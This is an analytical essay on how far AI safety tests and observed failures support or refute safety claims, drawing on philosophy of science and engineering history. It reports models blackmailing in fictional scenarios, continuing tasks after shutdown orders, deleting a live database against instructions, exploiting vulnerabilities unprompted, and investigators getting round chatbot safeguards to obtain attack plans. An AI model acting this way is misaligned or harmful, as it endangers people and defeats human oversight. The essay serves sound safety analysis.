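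### Anthropic's blackmail scenarios

In 2025 Anthropic published experiments in which models from several developers worked as assistants in fictional companies. In one scenario, the model learned from company email that an employee who stood in the way of its goal was having an affair. Models sometimes blackmailed the employee with this information. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, describes such scenarios as fictional ethical dilemmas but calls the models' actions egregiously misaligned.

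Summerfield and colleagues accept that the experiments show models can produce harmful, unethical behaviour, but object that they reveal little about how often models would do so in real life. They point out that, by Anthropic's own account, the scenario ruled out other ways of meeting the goal and put the model under strong pressure. They also compare a model to an actor who convincingly improvises a gangster, a performance that reveals little about what the actor wants or will do outside the theatre.

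The experiments refute the claim that these models never attempt blackmail in any situation, because "any situation" includes contrived scenarios like this one. They do not refute the claim that the models almost never attempt blackmail in ordinary use, because nobody can calculate a rate for ordinary use from a story written to make blackmail attractive. Much of the dispute would be resolved if each side stated which claim it was discussing.

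The role-play objection is weaker when a model can act on the world. The Next Web (2026) makes the fair point that the harm is the same whether or not the AI was only playing a part. If an assistant with access to real email sends someone a threat, that person has been threatened, whatever led the assistant to write it.

Lakatos's test can be applied to the role-play explanation, because it makes predictions of its own. If models blackmail because they recognise a story and play along, they should do it more often when they think the scenario is fictional. Anthropic found the opposite with Claude Opus 4, which blackmailed in about 55 per cent of the runs in which it stated that the scenario was real, compared with 6.5 per cent of those in which it stated that it was being tested. This counts against the simplest version of the objection but doesn't rule out role-play, because a model's statements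 may not reflect what drives its behaviour, and a model can follow the conventions of a thriller without calling the situation fictional.

In some shutdown experiments, researchers give a model a task to complete at all costs and then tell it to shut itself down, and the model sometimes carries on with the task. As a similar check, Summerfield and colleagues suggest giving a model equally contradictory instructions about something harmless, such as telling it to recommend one dessert and also that another is better. If the model is just as inconsistent about desserts, conflicting instructions would explain its behaviour without any wish to survive. That would be an important discovery about the cause, but the claim "it always obeys shutdown orders" would still be false, because the model ignored such an order, even if only because its instructions conflicted.

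### The GAO tests

In the spring of 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested four public AI platforms: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, two produced information for a bomb attack meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two produced information for attacks on the electrical grid, each in less than 12 hours. The safeguards responded every time by refusing, removing information or suspending accounts, but the investigators got around them with common techniques.

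GAO's tests depend on fewer doubtful assumptions than the blackmail experiments. The investigators used the public platforms with their safeguards on, so the tests resembled the conditions that the developers' safety claims cover. It also doesn't matter much whether a model took the request as real, because someone could use a workable attack plan even if the model wrote it as fiction.

Who judged the plans matters more. GAO checked them through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) adds that one of the people consulted was the commander of a big-city bomb squad. These checks are good evidence that the plans were feasible, although nobody carried them out. GAO also acknowledges that the information was not new, and that the platforms contributed by assembling it in hours instead of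 weeks or months. The results therefore refute the claim that the safeguards stop anyone from getting an attack plan, but not the claim that any dangerous information the model provides can be found elsewhere.

ABC News reports that the investigators randomly assigned each platform to one of the two scenarios and ran the experiment once on each. One success on a platform refutes the claim that such attempts never succeed there, but it is much weaker evidence about how often they succeed. For a single platform, one success in one attempt rules out, at 95 per cent confidence, only success rates below 5 per cent. If all four platforms had the same success rate, four successes in four attempts would rule out rates below about 47 per cent. Both figures apply only to people with skill and patience similar to the investigators'.

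GAO did not disclose which platform produced which plan, so readers cannot tell which two helped plan a bombing. But all four produced an attack plan of some kind, so the safeguards failed at least once on every platform.

### When an agent does real damage

An incident in real use removes some of the doubts about artificial tests. In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database, although the customer had told it not to make changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. Nobody had to argue about whether the scenario was realistic, and Replit accepted that the agent was its own product. The incident refutes the claim that the agent never destroys data against instructions, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

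PYMNTS's *White House Tests AI Hackers, Skips Open Models* describes two later incidents, one involving OpenAI and the other Anthropic, that happened without anyone directing an attack. In the OpenAI incident, the models found and used a vulnerability on their own. If that account is correct, it refutes the claim that OpenAI's models exploit vulnerabilities only when told to. Before counting the incident against a released product as well, an investigator would have to establish whether the models had that product's safeguards and permissions, since a developer's research version may have neither.

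An agent could damage a live system because it treated the system as an exercise, so even real damage doesn't prove that the agent took its situation as real. That explanation would matter for fixing the agent, but the damage would still refute a claim that the agent never does harm.

### How much should one failure change our minds?

The philosopher Jon Dorling used Bayes' theorem to work out how far a failed prediction should lower belief in each of the statements behind it. *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (Dorling, 1982) returns to an example he had published in 1979. Astronomers had observed that the moon was gradually speeding up, and they considered it a great triumph when Laplace calculated that Newton's theory explained this. John Couch Adams later found a mistake in the calculation, so the same observations now conflicted with the theory. Astronomers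 treated the conflict as a minor embarrassment and gave up the auxiliary assumption that effects such as tidal friction, which slows the Earth's rotation, were too small to matter.

Dorling argued that this was rational. He gave Newton's theory a starting probability of 90 per cent and the auxiliary assumption 60 per cent. He also assumed that, of the total probability given to rivals of Newton's theory, only about 2 per cent went to those that could have explained the observation. In his calculation, the conflict lowers the probability of the theory to 89.7 per cent and that of the auxiliary assumption to 0.3 per cent.

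The same numbers could arise in an AI test. Suppose a test harness, the software that runs a test and records the result, reports that a coding agent deleted a protected file. The safety claim, that the agent never does this, starts at 90 per cent. The auxiliary assumption that the harness is sound starts at 60 per cent, because somebody wrote it in a hurry. A faulty harness reports a deletion in half of all tests, whatever the agent does. A sound one reports a deletion only if it happened, and an unsafe agent deletes the file in 1 per cent of such tests. Out of 10,000 imaginary cases, this gives:

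| Safety claim | Harness | Cases | Reported deletions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True | Sound | 5,400 | 0 |
| True | Faulty | 3,600 | 1,800 |
| False | Sound | 600 | 6 |
| False | Faulty | 400 | 200 |

The harness reports a deletion in 2,006 cases. The safety claim is true in 1,800 of them (89.7 per cent), and the harness is sound in only six (0.3 per cent). Someone who sees the report should therefore lose almost all confidence in the harness but hardly change their opinion of the agent.

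If engineers had checked the harness carefully beforehand and were 99.9 per cent confident that it was sound, the same report would lower confidence in the safety claim from 90 to 30 per cent, and confidence in the harness only to 67 per cent. If the test were also so tempting that an unsafe agent would delete the file half the time, confidence in the safety claim would fall below 1 per cent, and confidence in the harness only to 99 per cent.

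Dorling found that the less probable statement does not always lose more probability. In his example, the theory fell from 60 to 56 per cent, while the auxiliary assumption fell from 90 to about 7 per cent. How well the alternatives explained the observation mattered more than the starting probabilities. In the example of the hastily written harness, a fault explains the reported deletion far better than an unsafe agent does, because even an unsafe agent rarely deletes the file.

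Mayo objects that such calculations do not solve Duhem's problem. Swapping the numbers assigned to the theory and the auxiliary assumption shifts the blame to the theory, and nothing in the calculation establishes which numbers are right. She also argues that the moon's motion alone showed only that scientists lacked good evidence for the auxiliary assumption, not that they had evidence against it, so a probability of 0.3 per cent for the assumption was far too low. To find the error, scientists should test the auxiliary assumption separately.

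Engineers could follow her advice by spending an afternoon running the test harness with an agent that does nothing. A faulty harness of the kind described above would report a deletion in about half of these runs, so its chance of ten clean runs would be only one in 1,024. If all ten runs were clean, the probability that the harness is sound would rise from 0.3 per cent to about 75 per cent, and the probability of the safety claim would fall from 89.7 per cent to about 22 per cent. The reported failure would then be serious evidence against the claim, with the original priors unchanged.

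### "Only a very special case"

Sometimes a developer accepts that a failure was real but denies that it matters. Dijkstra (1970) complained about this in *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition*. He wrote that everyone accepts that one counterexample refutes a mathematical conjecture, but when a program fails, its programmer explains that the failure was only "a very, very special case". Dijkstra thought programmers had done a decent job only if their program was flawless.

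Calling a failure a special case doesn't rescue the claim that a program never fails, because the program still failed. It can be a legitimate defence of the claim that a system is safe enough, but the developer then needs evidence that such cases are rare.

A single failure is stronger evidence against a claimed failure rate if it comes early. If a model fails less than once in 10,000 uses, the chance that it fails during its first ten is less than one in 1,000, so a failure that early would count heavily against the claim. One failure in 100,000 representative uses would fit the claim well.

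The severity of the failure also matters. If a developer promises that the chance of a disaster is below one in a million per year, a disaster in the first year is overwhelming evidence against the promise, although it doesn't strictly contradict it. When people can tolerate a harm only at extremely low rates, a single failure can therefore discredit the claim that a system is safe enough almost as thoroughly as it refutes the claim that the harm will never happen.

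Rarity is no defence against attackers, who can bring about the special case deliberately, as GAO's investigators did.

### What does a patch restore?

Suppose a developer fixes a failure, and the system now handles that input correctly. The claim that the old version was safe on every input is still false. The old failure does not refute the same claim about the new version, but fixing it does not prove that no other input will cause a failure.

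The failure is also evidence about how the developer builds and tests systems, and it remains evidence after the repair. Suppose a user thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that a system has no serious flaws, a 5 per cent chance that it has one, and a 5 per cent chance that it has a hundred. Each flaw has a one in 1,000 chance of coming to light in the first month. One flaw comes to light that month, and the developer repairs it perfectly. The system is now free of serious flaws only if it originally had exactly one. The probability of that is about 1 per cent, because a system with a hundred flaws was nearly a hundred times as likely to reveal one. The repair has made the system safer, but the user should be far less confident than before the failure that it has no serious flaws.

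These numbers are invented, and a user who thought a hundred flaws much less likely would recover more confidence. The most helpful evidence would show that the developer has removed the cause of the failure and not just one example of it. Lakatos's test for rescues works well for judging this. A filter that blocks the exact wording of a harmful prompt yields no predictions about anything else. If the developer has removed the cause, the model should also pass in related situations that nobody used to design the repair, and testers can check this.

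Anthropic responded to the blackmail results by trying to address their cause. It wrote training data in which fictional AI characters face the same kinds of scenario, choose differently and explain the values behind their choice. The Next Web reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the evaluation that includes blackmail. It also reports Anthropic's statement that the company has eliminated the behaviour from its production models. This is a universal claim, and the zero scores give it only limited support because the training scenarios were similar to those in the evaluation.

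*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier models acting as autonomous agents also sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled data and coached whistleblowers. Finding no blackmail in a test is evidence about these other failures only if the training change that prevented blackmail would prevent them too.

The companies in GAO's tests said they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring. Those improvements may well block the original prompts. To find out whether they also block others, investigators would have to repeat the tests with new prompts and as much time to get around the new safeguards as they had for the old ones.

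A restriction outside the model can restore a narrower claim more securely. After the database incident, Masad announced that Replit was separating the databases its agent uses during development from the live ones. If the software enforces this separation completely, an agent working on the development copy cannot delete the live data, whatever it tries and whether or not it learned anything from the incident. The claim doesn't cover an agent that a customer has deliberately connected to the live database.

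## Does the argument prove too much?

No finite number of tests proves that a bridge will never collapse, that a medicine will never harm a patient or that a trusted colleague will never steal. People rely on all three anyway, usually with good reason. If the testing asymmetry were enough to justify distrusting AI, it would justify distrusting almost everything.

Programmers who favour testing have the same complaint about Dijkstra's remark. They accept that it is formally correct but find it misleading, because inspection and proof can't guarantee the absence of errors either, and all three methods can still reduce errors to an acceptable level.

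In *Dijkstra's Aircraft*, Brucker asks readers which of two new aircraft they would choose to fly on. Engineers have proved the first one correct, but it has never completed a test flight. The second has completed over 1,000 successful test flights. The example suggests that testing can give people some confidence, but Brucker wants both proof for the most critical components and testing to check that the real hardware meets the proof's assumptions.

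Most passengers would probably choose the second aircraft. But by the 3/n rule, 1,000 flights without a crash are consistent with a crash rate as high as about one in 333, and hardly anyone would board an airliner at that risk. Passengers who would board the second aircraft must be relying on something besides the test flights, most likely their knowledge that manufacturers build new aircraft much like the thousands that already fly safely.

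*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) raises this objection against Yudkowsky and Soares, who give a chatbot's friendliness little weight as evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers trained the chatbot until it sounded friendly, and that many different goals could lead it to sound that way. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could say the same about a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The coworker might be generous or might be planning to poison everyone, but the second explanation is implausible without specific evidence of a plot.

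It is implausible that a colleague who brings cookies is trying to poison people, because people have accepted food from colleagues countless times and almost nobody has died of it. The cookies themselves are not evidence against the idea, since a poisoner would bring them too. Barnett and colleagues can point to a record for AI as well. Millions of people use chatbots every day, in many situations that never appeared in training, and they rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. This is good evidence about ordinary use, but much weaker evidence about what a model would do if such a plot could succeed, because no chatbot has yet been in that position.

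Pessimists can't treat the lack of proof that an AI is safe as evidence that it is malicious. In *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares don't ask for proof (nor does Yudkowsky in *AGI Ruin*), and they approve of society taking justified risks. They compare AI to a car heading for a cliff, not to one with faulty seat belts, because they think a superintelligence built with current knowledge would go wrong by default. The inability of tests to prove safety doesn't support this claim, since tests couldn't prove a safe system safe either.

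### Reliable software full of bugs

At the NATO conference in 1969, Hoare thought it was futile to test programs by sampling. In *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (Hoare, 1996), he asked why the gloomy predictions of that period had failed. Professionally written programs still reached customers with one to ten errors per thousand lines, yet telephone exchanges ran continuously on tens of millions of lines. Hoare cites an analysis of several thousand deaths that investigators had attributed to dependence on computers. Only about ten were due to software errors, mostly wrong radiation doses for cancer patients.

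Part of Hoare's explanation is management. Experienced reviewers examine a specification and a design before anyone writes code, and the designer has to convince them that the design will work. Hoare answers Dijkstra and Popper by arguing that a test of a product is really a test of the methods that produced it. When a defective item turns up in a well-run factory, engineers examine the production line until they find and remove the cause. If a program passes very severe tests at the first attempt, the methods behind it are probably sound, and those methods also produced the parts that nobody tested.

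This gives engineers a reason to extend test results to untested cases, but only if they understand their methods well enough to trace a failure to its source. AI developers often can't say which part of a model's training caused a failure. They can retrain the model until it passes, but that is closer to what Hoare calls debugging, which means correcting the error and getting on with the job. He also recommends writing far more tests than there is time to run and choosing among them at random at the last minute, so that programmers can't adapt the program to the tests. AI developers could do this without understanding their models any better.

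Hoare was surprised that debugging works as well as it does. He compares it to killing only the mosquitoes that bite you, which does nothing to control insects. He guesses that software has two populations of bugs, some that cause failures immediately and a larger number that hardly ever do. If users of a mature system find 100 new errors a year, and each would occur about once in 5,000 years, the system contains roughly half a million such errors. Correcting 100 a year would take 1,000 years to reduce the error rate by a fifth. Hoare concludes that at this stage it is better to leave them alone.

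The claim that such a system is "correct on every input" has half a million counterexamples, yet people are still right to rely on it. As Hoare explains, people use even general-purpose programs in highly stereotyped ways, and the first tests and customers cover most of these.

This explanation only partly fits chatbots. Many requests are routine, but people keep finding new uses for chatbots, and developers keep adding tools. Attackers are also a problem for Hoare's comparison, because someone who learns about a bug that rarely causes harm can make it cause harm every time.

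### What an engineer knows about untested loads

In *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science*, Dijkstra uses the example of a hammer to answer people who compare programs with other devices. If a hammer works on the smallest and largest nails in a range, we happily believe that it will work on all the nails in between, because the behaviour of most familiar devices changes gradually. But changing a single bit in a program can have drastic consequences.

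An engineer who knows that the stress in a bridge's beams rises with the load can test the bridge with the heaviest lorries and draw conclusions about all lighter ones. The theory justifies extending the result to lighter lorries, and the test mainly checks whether the engineer has applied the theory correctly.

AI developers have found a few regularities of this kind. In experiments on many-shot jailbreaking, for example, 256 invented dialogues overcame a model that had resisted five, so a model that resists 256 will probably resist five. But nobody has a theory that lists all the features of a prompt that matter or predicts whether each one makes failure more or less likely, and small changes in wording can still change what a model does.

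Even some optimists about safety doubt that results extend reliably to new prompts. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, as saying that making AI safe will be "a process of iterative refinement", as it was for cars and aeroplanes. Yet in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says that developers tune language models for common questions, and that a model can suddenly look "totally stupid" on one of the endless others. This sounds too harsh a description of models like Claude, which Alpöge used to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. But if he is even partly right, a developer can't infer good behaviour on rare prompts from good behaviour on common ones.

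Engineers also use safety margins to guard against gaps in their theories. Hoare writes that a civil engineer calculates the worst load on a beam and then tries to make the beam ten times stronger than that load requires, or at least twice as strong. Developers can build a similar margin into tests for dangerous abilities by checking that a model can't carry out an attack even with ten times the time and computing power that criminals are likely to have. There is no obvious equivalent for alignment, because nobody knows which quantity to increase.

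Developers can add margins around a model more easily than inside it. Hoare describes checking programs that searched a system's tables for suspicious entries and reset them to safe values, which lengthened the average time between crashes from hours to months. The occasional loss of data went unnoticed in a telephone exchange, but Hoare warns that it would be unacceptable in air traffic control. Likewise, a program that cancels an AI agent's suspicious actions works well only where a wrongly cancelled action does little harm.

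### Why airliners are a special case

Airliners seem to be the best evidence that tests can establish extreme reliability. US regulators require each safety-critical system in an airliner to fail less than once in a billion flight hours on average, and they assess new designs before they carry passengers. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) argues that the official method of assessment shouldn't work.

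Because no test can last a billion hours, engineers test components and combine the results. If two independent components each have a one in 10,000 chance of failing, the chance that both fail is one in 100 million. But failures may not be independent, since a flock of birds can hit two engines at once, and an engine that explodes can damage the rest of the aircraft. Experts also still disagree about the right type, number and speed of birds to use when testing whether an engine can survive bird strikes. In these tests, the engine runs at full power while testers fire freshly killed birds into it from a cannon. They don't use thawed birds because those have lost moisture.

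Yet the predictions turn out to be about right. A traveller would have to take a random flight every day for 19,000 years to have a better than even chance of dying in a crash. Downer attributes this accuracy to regulators really relying on the record of earlier aircraft that were almost the same. Manufacturers change their designs very cautiously. They put computerised flight controls and composite materials into airliners only after military aircraft had used them for decades.

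The aviation industry also learns from crashes. Two De Havilland Comets broke up in 1953 and 1954 because stress at the corners of their rectangular windows had caused fractures, which pressurisation tests had not revealed. Airliners have had oval windows ever since. The industry learns from smaller mistakes too. LSE Business Review's *Why flying is safer than ever* (2018) describes a US system, set up in 1976, that collects thousands of anonymous safety reports a month and gives people immunity for the mistakes they report.

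Concorde broke with the standard design, so much of that experience did not apply to it. Downer points out that only 14 Concordes entered service and that they made about 50,000 flights in 27 years, while Boeing 737s made about 232 million. Concorde is often remembered as very safe because it had only one serious accident in that time, but at that rate 737s would have crashed about 4,600 times. One accident is far too few for a reliable estimate of the rate, which is also why Concorde's record couldn't establish that it was safe. Downer thinks nuclear reactors have the same problem, because there are too few of them and their designs vary too much.

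Like the 737, a popular chatbot is used so much that its developers quickly gain experience of everyday use. It has more conversations in a day than Concorde had flights in its whole career. Barnett and colleagues argue that models from GPT-1 to GPT-5 became far more controllable because OpenAI released them, observed problems and patched them, much as the aviation industry learned from its crashes. But developers replace a model within months, and often want the new one to do things the old one couldn't. When it can, the new model is more like Concorde, because there is little experience of how it uses those abilities. Experience with the old model is a good guide to how the new one will answer everyday questions, but a poor guide to what it will do with its new abilities.

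### Medicines, drivers and colleagues

The World Economic Forum (2018) published a proposal to test self-driving cars the way regulators test new medicines. A clinical trial supports conclusions about future patients because human bodies are similar and researchers can choose participants who resemble the people who will take the drug. It doesn't support the claim that the drug never harms anyone. Even if none of 3,000 participants has a particular side effect, the drug could still cause it in one patient in 1,000, so regulators keep collecting reports after approval.

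A trial can be weak evidence about later use. Karnofsky, in *AI safety seems hard to measure*, says that studying current systems to learn about more capable ones is like studying human medicine only on lab mice. The comparison is fair for claims about future models but too pessimistic for claims about the everyday behaviour of a model about to be released, since testers can examine that very model.

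Unlike drugs, people can behave differently when they know they are being tested. A learner may drive carefully only beside an examiner, and a dishonest employee may steal only when nobody is looking. It can still be reasonable to trust drivers and employees, so the possibility that a system recognises its tests is not enough to make trusting it unreasonable.

The driving test works because it is combined with an age requirement. *A driver test for self driving cars* (2016) points out that a 12-year-old who drives brilliantly still doesn't get a licence. Age stands in, imperfectly, for the maturity to notice that something is wrong and handle situations the test didn't include. *From driverless dilemmas to more practical commonsense tests for automated vehicles* similarly argues that we presume people have the common sense to behave ethically in new situations on the road, but probably should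 not presume the same of automated vehicles.

We also trust colleagues because we have long experience of human beings, and because laws, audits and the risk of losing a job deter theft. Some of that experience may apply to language models, which learn from human writing. Barnett and colleagues argue that even the worst behaviour on Yudkowsky and Soares's list of examples, such as blackmail and flattery, is distinctly human rather than alien. If so, what we know about people is relevant to models, but it is only partly reassuring, because people with unchecked power often behave badly and we don't trust even colleagues we know well with everything.

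Employers can also limit what one dishonest person can do, for example by requiring two people to approve a large payment. The second approval adds much less protection if both approvers are copies of the same model, because whatever misleads one will probably mislead the other.

### Attackers and second chances

Nobody searches a typical bridge for the one spot where a small push would bring it down. Attackers do search banking software for flaws, but customers still use it. Their trust depends on banks repairing flaws quickly, watching for unusual payments and refunding stolen money. So trust can be reasonable even when there are adversaries, provided that somebody can detect an attack and limit the damage.

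For chatbots, the adversaries so far are mainly users. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect people to put superintelligent systems in environments with adversarially chosen inputs. That may be true of some future systems, but anyone can type into a public chatbot, and GAO's investigators got an attack plan from each of the four platforms they tried.

Arbital's *AI safety mindset* gives another reason to compare AI safety with computer security: a system smarter than its designers may find ways round their precautions. Optimists answer that the training process, unlike a hacker, doesn't look for ways to defeat the developers' methods, and that there is no hostile system to defend against unless training has already produced one. This is a good answer to people who assume that developers have an enemy from the start, but it doesn't help a developer who already has a trained model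 and wants to know whether it is hostile.

People can be safe even if the model isn't safe on every conceivable input. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* requires safe behaviour only on the dangerous inputs an AI actually receives. A developer can therefore make the task easier by controlling which inputs reach the model and what it can do in response.

Many uses of AI need very little assurance. If a model drafts an email and a person reads it before sending it, a mistake usually takes a minute to fix. A measured error rate is enough to decide whether to use the model, and a possible failure on some strange untested prompt hardly matters. The same model needs much stronger evidence of safety if it can send the emails and delete the originals.

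Even low-stakes failures can show how much tests miss. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* reports that Bing's early chatbot, known as "Sydney", misbehaved in long conversations, which its developers had apparently not anticipated. A more serious example is Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in Epic's internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which wasn't known when a prediction would have been useful.

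According to the essay, people will adopt AI slowly wherever mistakes are dangerous, partly because of regulation. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety concerns limited how quickly developers could expand each round of testing and improvement. This is a reasonable defence of learning from failures, as long as developers and customers do wait.

The disagreement about the "first critical try" is over whether people could learn the same way from failures of much more powerful systems. Barnett and colleagues expect many intermediate stages between powerless systems and ones that could take over the world. They compare systems at these stages to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut off but which couldn't conquer the world. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) goes further, arguing that detection is more important than prevention and that humanity can survive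 an unaligned superintelligence. If that is right, AI has much more in common with aviation than Yudkowsky thinks. But the history of aviation can't show that it is right, because no air crash has threatened the investigators' ability to study the wreckage and ground the fleet.

### From "not proved" to "not safe"

If someone argues that an AI system is unsafe, or even probably unsafe, only because nobody has proved it safe, the objection defeats that argument. By the same reasoning, the bridges people drive over every day would be unsafe, because nobody has proved that they will never fail.

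The comparison with older technologies doesn't show that AI deserves as much trust as bridges do. People who mention cars, planes and electricity have picked technologies that engineers eventually made acceptably safe. Downer's example, the nuclear plant at Fukushima, is less comforting because its safety assessments relied on mistaken assumptions about tsunamis and about whether its backup generators could fail together.

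So a developer still has to explain why good results should extend to untested cases. For a model that sorts customers' emails, the explanation can simply be that next month's emails will resemble last month's and that staff can correct a mistake. Such an explanation is much harder to give for an agent that could seize control of the systems meant to restrain it. *Giving AIs safe motivations* calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes", because developers need the agent to reject catastrophic options but can't safely test whether it would.

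Koopman, an engineer who works on the safety of self-driving cars, says that testing is meant to check that a good engineering process did what its engineers thought it did. *A driver test for self driving cars* asks anyone who wants to license a car based on a road test to say what corresponds to "being 16" in the vehicle, the design team or the development process. AI developers could point to a long record of very similar models in the same use, or to limits outside the model that keep any failure small enough to repair.
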